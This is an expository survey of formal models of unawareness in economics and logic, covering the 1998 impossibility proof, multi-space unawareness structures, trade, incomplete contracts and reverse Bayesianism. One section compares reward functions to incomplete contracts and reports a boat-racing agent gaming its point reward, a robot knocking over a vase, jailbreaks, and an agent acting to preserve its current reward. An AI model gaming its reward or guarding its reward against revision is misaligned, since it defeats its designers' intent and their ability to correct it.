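# Formal models of unawareness and agents whose picture of the world changes

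## The 1998 proof that a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

In economics, logic and philosophy, unawareness means that an agent has not conceived of a possibility. It differs from uncertainty, in which the agent has the possibility in mind but does not know whether it holds. Economists took up the subject because people sign contracts and buy firms without thinking of everything that could matter. Computer scientists came to it by studying reasoners with limited powers. Formal work goes back to the late 1980s, and much of it responds to a short 1998 proof that the usual model of knowledge cannot represent an unaware agent. Later researchers built richer models, worked out how beliefs should change after a discovery, and applied the ideas to artificial agents whose picture of the world changes as they learn.

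A homeowner hires a builder and never considers that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wants it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) takes this example from the economist Oliver Hart, who failed to foresee the problem when planning his own home. The homeowner does not know that the city will forbid the driveway, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information, and places it one step beyond risk and ambiguity. Under risk, an agent can assign probabilities to all the relevant contingencies; under ambiguity, he can list them but struggles to assign probabilities; and under unawareness, he cannot list them all.

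It is tempting to say that the homeowner simply gives the regulation probability zero. But whoever gives an event probability zero gives its negation probability one, and would bet everything he owns on that negation. The homeowner has no such confidence that his driveway is legal, because the question has never come up. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, turned the difference into a test of choices. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Contract 1 leaves the lawsuit with the buyer and contract 2 leaves it with the seller. Contract 3 also leaves it with the seller, but the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between 1 and 2, but should prefer 2 to 3, since he expects to pay the extra. A buyer who gives "no lawsuit" probability zero is indifferent between 2 and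 3 and should prefer 2 to 1. Indifference among all three fits neither buyer, since no probability measure gives zero to both an event and its negation. It does fit a buyer who has not thought of the lawsuit. (He has to be a buyer who skims long documents, since a careful reading of the clause would make him aware of it.)

### States, events and knowledge

The standard model starts from a state space Ω, the set of all complete ways the world might be. An event is a set of states, and it stands for the claim that is true in exactly those states. "The city forbids the driveway" is the set of states in which the city does so, and its negation ¬E is the set of all the other states. A possibility correspondence P gives, for each state ω, the set P(ω) of states that the agent considers possible when ω is the true one. The agent knows E at ω if E holds in every state he considers possible there.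 The knowledge operator K collects the states where this is so:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

In the textbook version, P divides Ω into cells that do not overlap, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell. Knowledge then obeys negative introspection, which means that an agent who does not know E knows that he does not know it. In symbols, ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)). The homeowner violates this principle, so several economists hoped to represent unawareness by letting the sets P(ω) overlap.

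Dekel and colleagues tested the hope on a story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson, adapted from the economist John Geanakoplos. The dog would bark at a human intruder, and the cat would howl at a dog intruder. Let a be the state with a human intruder, b the state with a dog intruder, and c the state with no intruder. In a the dog barks and Watson realizes what has happened, so P(a) = {a}. In b the cat howls, so P(b) = {b}. In c neither animal makes a sound. Holmes would infer that nobody came, but Watson infers nothing from the silence and still considers all three states possible, so P(c) = {a, b, c}.

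At c, Watson seems not to have thought of the barking that a human intruder would have caused, and the calculation supports this. He knows {a} only at a, so the states where he does not know it are {b, c}. He knows {b, c} only at b, so the states where he does not know that he does not know {a} are {a, c}. Further rounds alternate between these two sets, and only c is in both. At c, then, Watson does not know {a}, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. Let U be the unawareness operator, where U(E) is the set of states in which the agent has not conceived of the event E. If unawareness is simply this endless lack of knowledge, then U({a}) = {c}, which looks right.

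The trouble comes with the event that Watson is unaware of {a}, which is itself a set of states, {c}. He never knows {c}, because no P(ω) fits inside it, so "Watson does not know {c}" is true everywhere. An event that is true everywhere is Ω, and Watson always knows Ω. He therefore always knows that he does not know {c}, which means that U({c}) is empty, and so U(U({a})) = ∅. Watson has not conceived of a human intruder, yet he has conceived of the event that he has not conceived of one. A person may well suspect that he is missing something, but it is less plausible that he has in mind exactly what it is.

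### The narrower result of 1994

Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had already found a difficulty of this kind in 1994. They defined awareness in terms of knowledge: an agent is aware of E if he knows E or knows that he does not know it. They added an axiom of symmetry, by which an agent is aware of E if and only if he is aware of its negation. *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1999) restates the result, which is that adding symmetry to the logic S4 yields S5. In S4 an agent knows only truths, knows what he knows and knows every logical consequence of it. S5 adds negative introspection, by which an agent who does not know something knows that he does not know it. Under their definition, this amounts to awareness of everything. *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory* (Bacharach and Mongin, 1994), the foreword to the journal issue that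 carried the 1994 paper, presented that paper as a critique of the model with non-overlapping cells.

The result depends on a definition of unawareness that one can reasonably dispute. Dekel and colleagues pointed to the event {a, b}, "there was an intruder". At c, Watson does not know it and does not know that he does not know it, so by the 1994 definition he is unaware of it. Yet, oddly, he does know at c that he does not know that he does not know it, so two levels of ignorance do not guarantee a third. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, raised a different objection. An investor falsely believes that he knows a firm to be profitable. He does not know it, because it is false, and he does not know that he does not know it, because he thinks he does. The definition therefore counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about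 it.

### Three axioms and two theorems

The 1998 paper avoids these disputes by leaving U undefined. U can be any operator on events that meets three conditions for every event E.

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that he does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. In no state does the agent know that he is unaware of the specific event E.
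- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Plausibility concerns failing to think of something, not failing to understand it. A doctor who hears the word "AIDS" for the first time knows that she does not know what it means, whereas a doctor working decades before the disease appeared could not have had that thought.

Watson's case meets the first two conditions and fails the third. The first theorem, which has a four-line proof, shows that this result is not specific to the example.

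1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by the second half of plausibility, with the event U(E) in the place of E.
3. K(U(E)) = ∅, by KU introspection, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is the whole space Ω.
4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω).

So in any state where the agent is unaware of something, he does not know Ω, the event that is true in every state. This conflicts with two common assumptions about knowledge. The first is necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent always knows what is true everywhere. Then ¬K(Ω) is empty, so U(E) = ∅ for every E, and the agent is never unaware of anything. The second is monotonicity, which means that an agent who knows a claim also knows what follows from it, so K(E) ⊆ K(F) whenever E ⊆ F. Since every event F lies inside Ω, K(F) ⊆ K(Ω). Line 4 then gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for every F, so an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing.

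Either assumption is enough for the result, and any K derived from a possibility correspondence satisfies both, so allowing the possibility sets to overlap does not help. Dekel and colleagues credit Tim van Zandt with the observation that plausibility, monotonicity and a mild condition against false knowledge already imply KU introspection. This leaves AU introspection as the axiom that possibility correspondences cannot accommodate.

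Formally, one can keep a single state space by giving up both assumptions. Dekel and colleagues wrote down a three-state model, with K and U listed event by event, in which all three axioms hold and the agent at c is unaware of {c} and of {a, b}. At c he knows {a, c} but does not know Ω. To judge whether that makes sense, they considered the sentences that events represent. Anyone who is aware of a claim should know an obvious tautology about it, such as "if the city forbids the driveway, then the city forbids the driveway". In a standard model that tautology is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. The requirement becomes ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω), which they call weak necessitation. The three-state model violates it because the agent at c is aware of Ω but does not know it.

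The second theorem adds weak necessitation to the three axioms. The contrapositive of weak necessitation is that an agent who does not know Ω is unaware of every event, or ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F) for all F. By line 4 above, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), so U(E) ⊆ U(F). Since E and F are arbitrary, U(E) = U(F). Plausibility then gives U(E) = U(F) ⊆ ¬K(G) for every event G. An agent who is unaware of any one event is therefore unaware of every event and knows nothing. This is the stronger of the two results because it assumes only that people recognize trivial truths about matters they have already thought of.

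### Which assumption to drop

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to the combination of two assumptions in the standard model. The first, real states, is that in every state each sentence is either true or false, and obvious tautologies are true. The second, event sufficiency, is that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, then in any state the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. A person can grasp one sentence and miss an equivalent one, which is a reason to give up event sufficiency, but they thought it at least as natural to give up real states. The standard model uses the same states for the analyst's description of how the world might be and for the agent's own. If the agent has never thought of the driveway rule, his states should not include it.

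Their appendix gives a minimal example. State a is real, and state b is the world as the agent pictures it when a obtains. In the homeowner's case, "The city forbids the driveway" has a truth value at a but none at b, so at a he is unaware of it. "He does not know that he is unaware of the rule" is true at a and also has no truth value at b. Line 3 of the proof then fails, because this last claim is no longer true at every state, and the homeowner can know the tautologies he understands without knowing this claim. The paper offers the construction only to show where the negative result stops applying, but it points towards the main repair in the later literature, which uses several state spaces, some with poorer vocabularies than others.

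Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, do not accept that a repair is necessary. They grant that the theorems are valid but deny that these establish the claim in the 1998 paper's title. The proofs need the three axioms to hold at every state, but the arguments for the axioms concern situations that the analyst wants to describe. A model also contains states that only represent what the agent cannot rule out. For example, an analyst who models rational players who doubt one another's rationality must include states with irrational players, without predicting that any player will be irrational. Dekel and colleagues themselves let classical logic fail at such auxiliary states, so it is unclear why their axioms should have to hold there.

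Fritz and Lederman support this with a model that has a single, ordinary space of four states. At state 1 the agent considers all four states possible, and at each other state she considers only that state possible. At 1 she can distinguish state 1 from the rest, but cannot distinguish 2, 3 and 4 from each other. At 2 she can also single out state 2, and similarly at 3 and 4. She is unaware of the event {2} at 1, 3 and 4, so U({2}) = {1, 3, 4}. She is unaware of U({2}) at the same three states, as AU introspection requires. At 3 and 4 she knows that she is unaware of {2}, which violates KU introspection there, but at 1 she does not know it. If the model is meant to describe only the situation at state 1, all three axioms hold where they matter and the agent is still unaware of something. She also has awareness of unawareness at 1, since she knows that there is something she has not conceived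 of, without knowing what it is.

Fritz and Lederman thus keep necessitation and give up the demand that the axioms hold everywhere. This seems a small concession, but it does not avoid a second impossibility result, which they prove themselves and which needs its axioms at only one state. Suppose that awareness of a claim brings awareness of its negation, and that awareness of a conjunction brings awareness of each conjunct. Let the agent be aware of some event E. Since E = E ∩ Ω, she is aware of Ω, and hence of its negation ∅. But ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, so she is aware of every event. A single space can therefore represent an agent who is aware of some events but not others only if one denies that awareness of a conjunction carries over to its parts.

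Whether that is tolerable depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman separate three notions: attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it, such as working out whether a long formula is true. Processing is a relation to sentences, and there the rule about conjunctions is fairly natural. Attending and conceiving, they argue, are relations to events, which don't have parts the way sentences do. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are the same event, the empty one, so someone with no concept of a black hole can still conceive of it under the first description. A reader who finds this strained will want finer objects than sets of states, and the 1998 diagnosis then becomes persuasive again. The homeowner understands "city", "rule" and "driveway", and so suffers from inattention rather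 than a missing concept. For attention, Fritz and Lederman doubt even the plausibility axiom, since people know that there are more than four stars without attending to it.

Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, also defends models built on one set of possible worlds, and likewise makes the force of the theorem depend on how finely one divides the contents of thought. Holliday uses the same distinction between events and sentences to challenge line 2 of the proof. That line uses only the second half of plausibility, which Holliday rejects. If an agent can never know F, then "she does not know F" is true in every state and is therefore the event Ω, which she knows. It does not follow that she has thought of F. A student who is aware of a number need not be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it. Holliday's weaker axiom applies the second half only to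 events that the agent knows in at least one state. This makes unawareness possible again, in a model whose states may leave some questions open. The approach has familiar drawbacks. Here too, awareness of a conjunction does not guarantee awareness of its parts, and an agent can count as knowing that she does not know something she has never thought of.

Alex Rathke disputes the proof's assumption of necessitation. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke 2023) argued that negative introspection yields necessitation, that unawareness destroys negative introspection, and that necessitation must therefore fail for any unaware agent. The inference is invalid, since necessitation can hold on other grounds, as it does in the Watson example. The later version, *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke 2024), makes necessitation fail by definition. The agent's possibility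 set is empty at certain states, and under a revised operator K′ he knows E only where that set is non-empty and lies inside E. Necessitation then weakens to K′(Ω) = Ω \ U′(Ω), where U′ is the matching unawareness operator, and the last step of the proof no longer produces a contradiction.

The drawback is close to the one already shown in the second 1998 theorem. Where the possibility set is empty, the agent knows no event and is unaware of every event, so the model does not describe a homeowner who has overlooked just one rule. Rathke's example has four states, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = Ω. At c the agent is unaware of everything. At d he is unaware of {a} in particular, and AU introspection fails there as it did for Watson, because U′({a}) = {c, d} while U′(U′({a})) is only {c}.

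## Unawareness structures, from 2006, and contracts between unequally aware parties

In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004, published as a journal article in 2006), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper turned the idea of several state spaces into a general model for any number of people. Their unawareness structure is a family of spaces, ordered from poorer to richer vocabulary. In their example, a firm has an owner and a potential buyer. The owner realizes that the firm may face a lawsuit, but he has never thought of an innovation that could raise its value. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit.

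### Spaces, events and negation

Let n stand for "the innovation succeeds" and l for "the lawsuit happens". The example needs four spaces, which have no states in common:

- the full space, with the states (n, l), (n, ¬l), (¬n, l) and (¬n, ¬l);
- the innovation space, with the states n and ¬n;
- the lawsuit space, with the states l and ¬l;
- the bare space, with a single state whose description mentions neither.

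In general the spaces form a lattice, so any group of spaces has a least rich space that can express everything they can. For the innovation and lawsuit spaces, this is the full space. A projection maps each richer space onto each poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express. The state (n, ¬l) projects to n in the innovation space, to ¬l in the lawsuit space and to the single state of the bare space.

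An event, written B↑, consists of a base set B within one space S, together with every state in a richer space that projects into B, so an arbitrary set of states no longer counts as an event. "The lawsuit happens" has the base set {l}, so the event is {l, (n, l), (¬n, l)}. The negation of an event consists of the rest of its base space and the richer states that project there, which in this case gives {¬l, (n, ¬l), (¬n, ¬l)}. Three of the nine states are in neither set: n, ¬n and the single state of the bare space. The lawsuit is neither true nor false in those states, because their vocabulary cannot express it. Each space S also has its own empty event, ∅^S, which is a contradiction in the vocabulary of S. Its negation is S↑, the trivial truth in that vocabulary.

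Possibility sets work as before, except that they can lie in a poorer space than the true state. At every state of the full space, the owner's possibility set is {l, ¬l}, so he is uncertain about the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation. The buyer's is {n, ¬n}. Possibility sets at states in the poorer spaces represent what each believes about the other. At n and at ¬n, the owner's possibility set is the single state of the bare space, so the buyer believes that he is thinking only of the firm itself. She is right that he is unaware of the innovation, but she cannot conceive that he is considering a lawsuit.

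Heifetz and colleagues require the true state to project into the agent's possibility set, and that set to be the same at every state he considers possible. Further conditions keep his knowledge consistent across spaces, so when a projection erases part of a state's description, he learns nothing new and forgets nothing that the poorer vocabulary can still express. As a result, agents can miss facts but never know anything false.

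### Why the 1998 axioms now hold

As before, an agent knows E wherever his possibility set fits inside E. If no state qualifies, K(E) is the empty event in the vocabulary of E. Unawareness follows from knowledge, in the way that Modica and Rustichini proposed:

U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).

None of the owner's possibility sets fits inside the event N, "the innovation succeeds", so K(N) is empty. Its negation ¬K(N) contains the six states whose vocabulary includes the innovation, and none of his possibility sets fits inside that either. He therefore does not know that he does not know N, and U(N) consists of those six states. Replacing N with U(N) in the calculation gives the same six states, so he is also unaware of being unaware, as AU introspection requires. He never knows U(N), which is KU introspection, and plausibility holds by definition. He also does not know whether the lawsuit will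 happen, but in this case he knows that he does not know, because his possibility set {l, ¬l} fits inside the event of his not knowing.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three axioms hold in every such structure, along with necessitation, monotonicity and weak necessitation. They give up the 1998 assumption of real states, and the four-line proof then reaches a harmless conclusion. If S is the base space of E, then K(U(E)) is still empty, but its negation is only S↑, not the set of all states. The last line becomes U(E) ⊆ ¬K(S↑). The owner therefore does not know the tautology "the innovation succeeds or it does not", as one would expect, but he still knows tautologies about the lawsuit.

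Fritz and Lederman's result about conjunctions does not apply here, for a similar reason. It requires a single empty event that belongs to every vocabulary, but here a contradiction about the lawsuit and a contradiction about the innovation are different events. Awareness of a conjunction can therefore imply awareness of its parts without making the agent aware of everything.

Other models also get this effect. In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept a single state space and attached to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. In their model, an agent explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and it is true in every state she considers possible. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung listed objects instead of sentences, and Board, Chung and Schipper (2010), in *Two models of unawareness*, showed how to translate any 2006 unawareness structure into an object-based one.

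In the 2006 model, an agent's own picture contains only his space and the poorer ones below it. He can think that others have missed something he sees, but not that they see something he has missed. He therefore cannot be aware of his own unawareness, which matters for anyone who expects to make discoveries. Schipper describes how Halpern and Leandro Rêgo worked on this problem. Their 2009 logic let an agent know that he was unaware of something, but not be unsure whether he was. Their 2013 version allowed this uncertainty by separating the language available at a state from the part of it that the agent is aware of.

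### Trade between people who have missed different things

Heifetz and colleagues set the value of the firm at 100 if neither event happens. The innovation adds 10 and the lawsuit subtracts 10. Suppose the buyer offers 100. She thinks the firm is worth either 100 or 110, so in her view she may gain and cannot lose. The owner thinks it is worth either 90 or 100, so he is glad to sell. Neither finds the other's willingness suspicious, because each believes that the other values the firm at exactly 100 and is indifferent.

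In a standard model this cannot happen if people know only truths, which means that each person considers the true state possible. Suppose it is common knowledge that both are willing to trade at 100. In every state consistent with this common knowledge, the buyer's willingness means that the firm is worth at least 100, and the owner's means that it is worth at most 100. The firm is therefore worth exactly 100, and nobody expects to gain. The argument fails in an unawareness structure because the value of the firm can change when a projection erases the lawsuit. Merging all nine states into one ordinary space would not give the same model, because the agents would then hold false beliefs and the 1998 proof would apply again.

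Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2007), in *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games*, added probabilities. In this version the firm is worth 100 if sales are high and 80 if they are low. The innovation adds 20 and the lawsuit subtracts 20, and each of these three uncertainties has even odds. The buyer expects a value of 100 and the owner expects 80, while each is certain that the other expects 90, so both strictly prefer to trade at a price of 90. Their beliefs still come from a common prior, which here means one probability distribution for each space, with those on poorer spaces derived from those on richer ones by ignoring whatever the projections erase. A common prior rules out this kind of trade in a standard model, but with unawareness it no longer does so in every state.

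In a finite structure, a common prior that gives positive weight to every type of agent still rules out common certainty that both sides strictly prefer to trade. Common certainty means that everyone is certain of it, everyone is certain that everyone is certain, and so on. The example is consistent with this result because the buyer thinks that the owner is indifferent at 90. Unaware traders are wrong only about matters outside their vocabulary, and a common prior constrains their beliefs about the matters they share.

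Heifetz and colleagues conclude that even a tiny transaction fee rules out speculative trade, which seems too strong as a prediction about behavior. With a fee of one cent, the buyer would expect the owner to refuse an offer of 90, but if she made it anyway, he would accept. The fee removes the common certainty that both are willing to trade.

The same paper shows that a mistake about someone else's awareness can be expensive. Two mathematicians, Emmy and Nicolai, can each solve a problem now or later. Solving it now costs an extra $100,000. The first to solve it wins $180,000, and they share the prize if they finish together. Both have also noticed an idea that would win a further $1 million. Emmy is sure that Nicolai has not noticed it and will therefore wait, so she waits too, expecting to do slightly better that way. Nicolai knows what she believes, so he solves the problem now and makes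 $1,080,000, while Emmy gets nothing.

Games that unfold over time raise a further problem because players can discover new moves during play. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies, often because they have learned them from earlier play. As Schipper points out, players cannot have learned how others use a move they had never thought of. Many of these models therefore rely on rationalizability, which requires only that players choose sensibly given beliefs they could reasonably hold. When an opponent makes a player aware of a new possibility, the player should also ask why.

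### Contracts and contingencies that nobody mentioned

The homeowner's agreement with his builder is an incomplete contract because it does not cover a circumstance that turned out to matter. Since the 1980s, economists have used incomplete contracts to explain who owns a firm's assets and who has the right to make decisions. They usually attribute the gaps in these contracts to the cost of foreseeing, describing or enforcing every contingency.

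Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that this explanation is hard to reconcile with another assumption in the same models, that the parties choose their investments by working out what each choice will bring them. To do this, the parties must be able to put probabilities on their future payoffs, even if they cannot describe the events behind those payoffs. Maskin and Tirole showed that this ability is often enough for the parties to do as well as if they could describe the events in the contract.

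A buyer and a seller who cannot yet say which component they will trade can still agree on a price for the case in which the best component is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 30. More generally, they number the possible actions instead of naming them, and the contract specifies a number and a payment for each pattern of payoffs. Once both parties see the actual state, they fill in the physical details. A court cannot check what the component is worth to the buyer, so the contract also includes a procedure in which telling the truth is in both parties' interest.

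The theorem has three main conditions.

1. The parties' beliefs about payoffs must match the beliefs they would hold if they could describe every state. The probability of a payoff pattern, given their investments, must equal the total probability of all the states that produce it.
2. The parties must be able to commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they cannot, a version of the result still holds when they are risk averse.
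3. The best fully described contract must be "welfare-neutral". If two states differ only in ways that do not affect anyone's preferences, it must give everyone the same utility in both. This fails in the textbook case of a risk-neutral employer who pays a worker according to profit. Her preferences are the same whatever the profit turns out to be, yet the best contract makes pay depend on it.

Real unawareness breaks the first condition. In the simpler version of the firm example, the buyer allows for values of 100 and 110. If the lawsuit comes and the innovation does not, the firm is worth 90, and a contract based on her forecast has no clause for that payoff. If she suspected she was missing something, she could add an allowance for bad surprises, but she would have no way to give it the right probability. The theorem therefore covers events that people cannot describe but whose payoffs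 they can forecast. Maskin also notes in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* that indescribability can matter where the theorem's hypotheses fail.

One party to a contract has often thought of something the other has missed, and must decide whether to mention it. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) studied a buyer who hires a contractor without having thought of all the costs he might have. The contractor knows his own cost and every possible cost. He can point out possibilities the buyer has missed before she offers a menu of quantities and payments.

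If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost contractor voluntarily tells her about them, since otherwise her menu would contain nothing worth accepting. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her. A low-cost contractor earns more when she doesn't know that costs can be so low, and the other contractors would look expensive if she found out.

These results assume that quantities and payments come in whole units, that the buyer's beliefs have a regular, single-peaked shape (log-concavity), and that she is somewhat cautious about excluding possibilities. They also assume reverse Bayesianism, under which a disclosure does not change the relative probabilities of the old costs that she cannot rule out.

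A buyer can do better by designing the whole procedure. In *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), Pram and Schipper proposed a procedure in which a mediator collects itemized bids and tells everyone which items anyone has listed. Each bidder must then price the full list without changing earlier prices, and the process repeats until nobody adds an item.

In their example, one contractor lists item a at 23 and item b at 41, for a total of 64. A rival lists b at 38 and c at 29, for a total of 67. After the mediator pools the lists, the first contractor prices c at 16 and the rival prices a at 19, which brings the totals to 80 and 86. The first contractor is cheaper both before and after the pooling, but a buyer who valued the project at 70 would now know not to go ahead.

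Pram and Schipper prove that payments can make truthful reporting best for each participant, whatever the others do. The payments extend a standard scheme in which people bear the effect of their reports on everyone else, and they can include a reward for being the first to reveal everything that the group knows. The outcome is efficient given the participants' pooled awareness, the process takes at most three rounds, and one version never runs a deficit. The proof assumes that money enters everyone's utility additively and that each person's costs or benefits do not depend on the others' private information. In the no-deficit version, the winning contractor in the example would bear a cost of 80 and receive no payment. This flaw also exists without unawareness, and they propose a separate procurement auction that avoids it. No version can introduce a contingency that no participant has thought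 of.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In 2016 OpenAI described a system trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used the case to compare a reward function with a contract. A reward function is supposed to specify how good every action is in every state, but in practice it reflects what people want only in the circumstances its designers thought about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards, like incomplete contracts, are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

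They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for faulty rewards:

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards go wrong |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | Designers cannot either, so the agent causes side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| A court cannot verify some facts, or nobody can describe them clearly | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn some goals |
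| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill gaps | Designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| One side gains by leaving something out | Designers withhold information on purpose, or an agent acts to preserve its current reward |

Only the first row concerns unawareness. In the other rows, the designer may be fully aware of the contingency and still leave it out. The first row itself covers more than one kind of failure. The boat's designers knew about the targets and the finish line but did not foresee a strategy, whereas a designer who has never thought of some object has a poorer vocabulary, in the sense of the 2006 model.

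A contract that does not mention vases leaves open how to treat a broken one, whereas a reward function that does not mention them in effect assigns a penalty of zero for breaking one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, although her contract does not mention vases either. She knows that the community would count the damage against her, through the courts, her reputation or her own sense of guilt.

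They propose that AI systems learn to fill gaps in the same way, by predicting which actions a community would judge wrongful and penalizing those actions when choosing what to do. They do not want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the setting. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase may be acceptable, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

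This would help when the designer has overlooked something that the community already has views about. It would help less when a situation is new to everyone, and it assumes the robot can recognize the vase as a vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask a question that is also studied in the formal work on unawareness, but they do not use its models. They cite Maskin and Tirole on contingencies that people cannot describe, but not the 1998 impossibility proof or the work of Fagin and Halpern or of Heifetz and colleagues.

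In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), including Gillian Hadfield, apply the argument to large language models. Developers often train these models with a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Stanczak and colleagues treat the model's behavior and this reward as a contract, which is incomplete because the people making the choices see only a limited range of situations. They trace several familiar failures to the gaps, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and long-winded answers that score well without being helpful. A model might also suggest a bar to someone in a place that prohibits alcohol, because no one included that local norm in its reward.

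They suggest using social norms, economic methods for weighing competing interests, and legal and institutional oversight to fill such gaps. They also argue that some uncertainty will always remain, so the people whom a model affects should help decide what it ought to do. Their position paper deliberately leaves the technical details to later work, and it does not settle how well a model trained on existing norms would handle a case that no one foresaw when those norms formed.

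## Revising beliefs after a discovery: reverse Bayesianism, from 2013, and its critics

When the homeowner hears that the city might forbid his driveway, he has to decide how likely that is and whether to change any of his other beliefs. Under conditioning, the standard rule for revising beliefs, someone who learns that A is true sets his new probability for any B to P(A and B)/P(A), using his old probabilities. The homeowner can't apply this rule because he had no old probability for the regulation, not even zero. He has also learned only that the regulation might exist, not that it does. Conditioning removes states and scales up the probabilities of those that remain, whereas awareness growth adds states or splits existing ones.

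### States built from acts and consequences

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, built the state space from what an agent can do and what might come of it. A state assigns one consequence to every act. Suppose the homeowner can hire Ann or Ben, and either might finish on time or late. Two acts and two consequences make four states:

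| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire Ann | on time | late | on time | late |
| Hire Ben | on time | on time | late | late |

If he discovers a third consequence, "the city stops the work", there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. If he instead discovers a third act, hiring Cal, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, because each old state splits into one where Cal finishes on time and one where Cal is late.

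The agent need not consider every conceivable state possible. If the city treats all builders alike, only one of the five new states can occur, the one in which it stops both Ann and Ben. An agent can also discover that a state he had dismissed is possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realizing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever. Conditioning cannot handle this case either, because it never raises a probability from zero.

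Karni and Vierø assume that the agent maximizes expected utility both before and after a discovery, and they use further axioms to link her preferences at the two times. Under the axiom of invariant risk preferences, the discovery does not change her preference between two lotteries, which pay out consequences with stated probabilities, provided that she already knew of all the prizes. When she discovers a new consequence, the other linking axiom is awareness consistency, under which the discovery does not change her preference between two acts that differ only in states she already knew of.

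Together these axioms determine how old beliefs carry over. Suppose the homeowner gives s1 to s4 the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. He is then indifferent between a bet with a prize worth 3 units of utility in s1 and a bet with a prize worth 4 units in s2, each yielding nothing otherwise, since 0.4 × 3 = 0.3 × 4. Once he has thought of the city, awareness consistency requires him to remain indifferent, and invariant risk preferences requires the prizes to keep their utilities of 3 and 4. The new probabilities of s1 and s2 must therefore still be in the ratio 4 to 3.

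The same argument works for any two old states s and t that he thought possible. If π is his old probability and π′ his new one, then

π′(s)/π′(t) = π(s)/π(t).

This is reverse Bayesianism. If he gives a probability of 0.2 to the city stopping the work, the probabilities of the four old states fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Conditioning the new beliefs on those four states gives back the original probabilities, hence the name. When he discovers a new act, each old state splits into a group of states, and the rule applies to these groups. Together they cover the whole new space, so each group keeps the probability of its old state.

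Later work changed the axioms. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, note a proof by Dominiak and Tserenjigmid that the axiom of invariant risk preferences is redundant given the others, so the result depends mainly on awareness consistency. The 2020 paper also allows a discovery to rule out old states. For example, an injured athlete thinks that a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will be ready next year. He then discovers that the drug is addictive, which rules out next month and means that he might never compete again. The revised rule preserves probability ratios only among the old states that remain possible, and here only one does, so there is no ratio to preserve.

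### How much the rule leaves open

*Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper 2025) gives a smaller example. An agent who has thought only about p gives it a probability of 2/3 and not-p a probability of 1/3. She then conceives of q, which splits each state in two. One posterior that obeys the rule gives 3/6 to "p and q" and 1/6 each to "p but not q", "q but not p" and "neither". The two p states add up to 4/6 and the other two to 2/6, so p is still twice as likely as not-p.

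But (2/6, 2/6, 1/6, 1/6) obeys the rule too, as does every distribution of the form

(2a/3, 2(1 − a)/3, b/3, (1 − b)/3),

where a and b are any numbers from 0 to 1. The probability of q is then (2a + b)/3, which can also be anything from 0 to 1. It is 2/3 in Schipper's posterior and 1/2 in the alternative.

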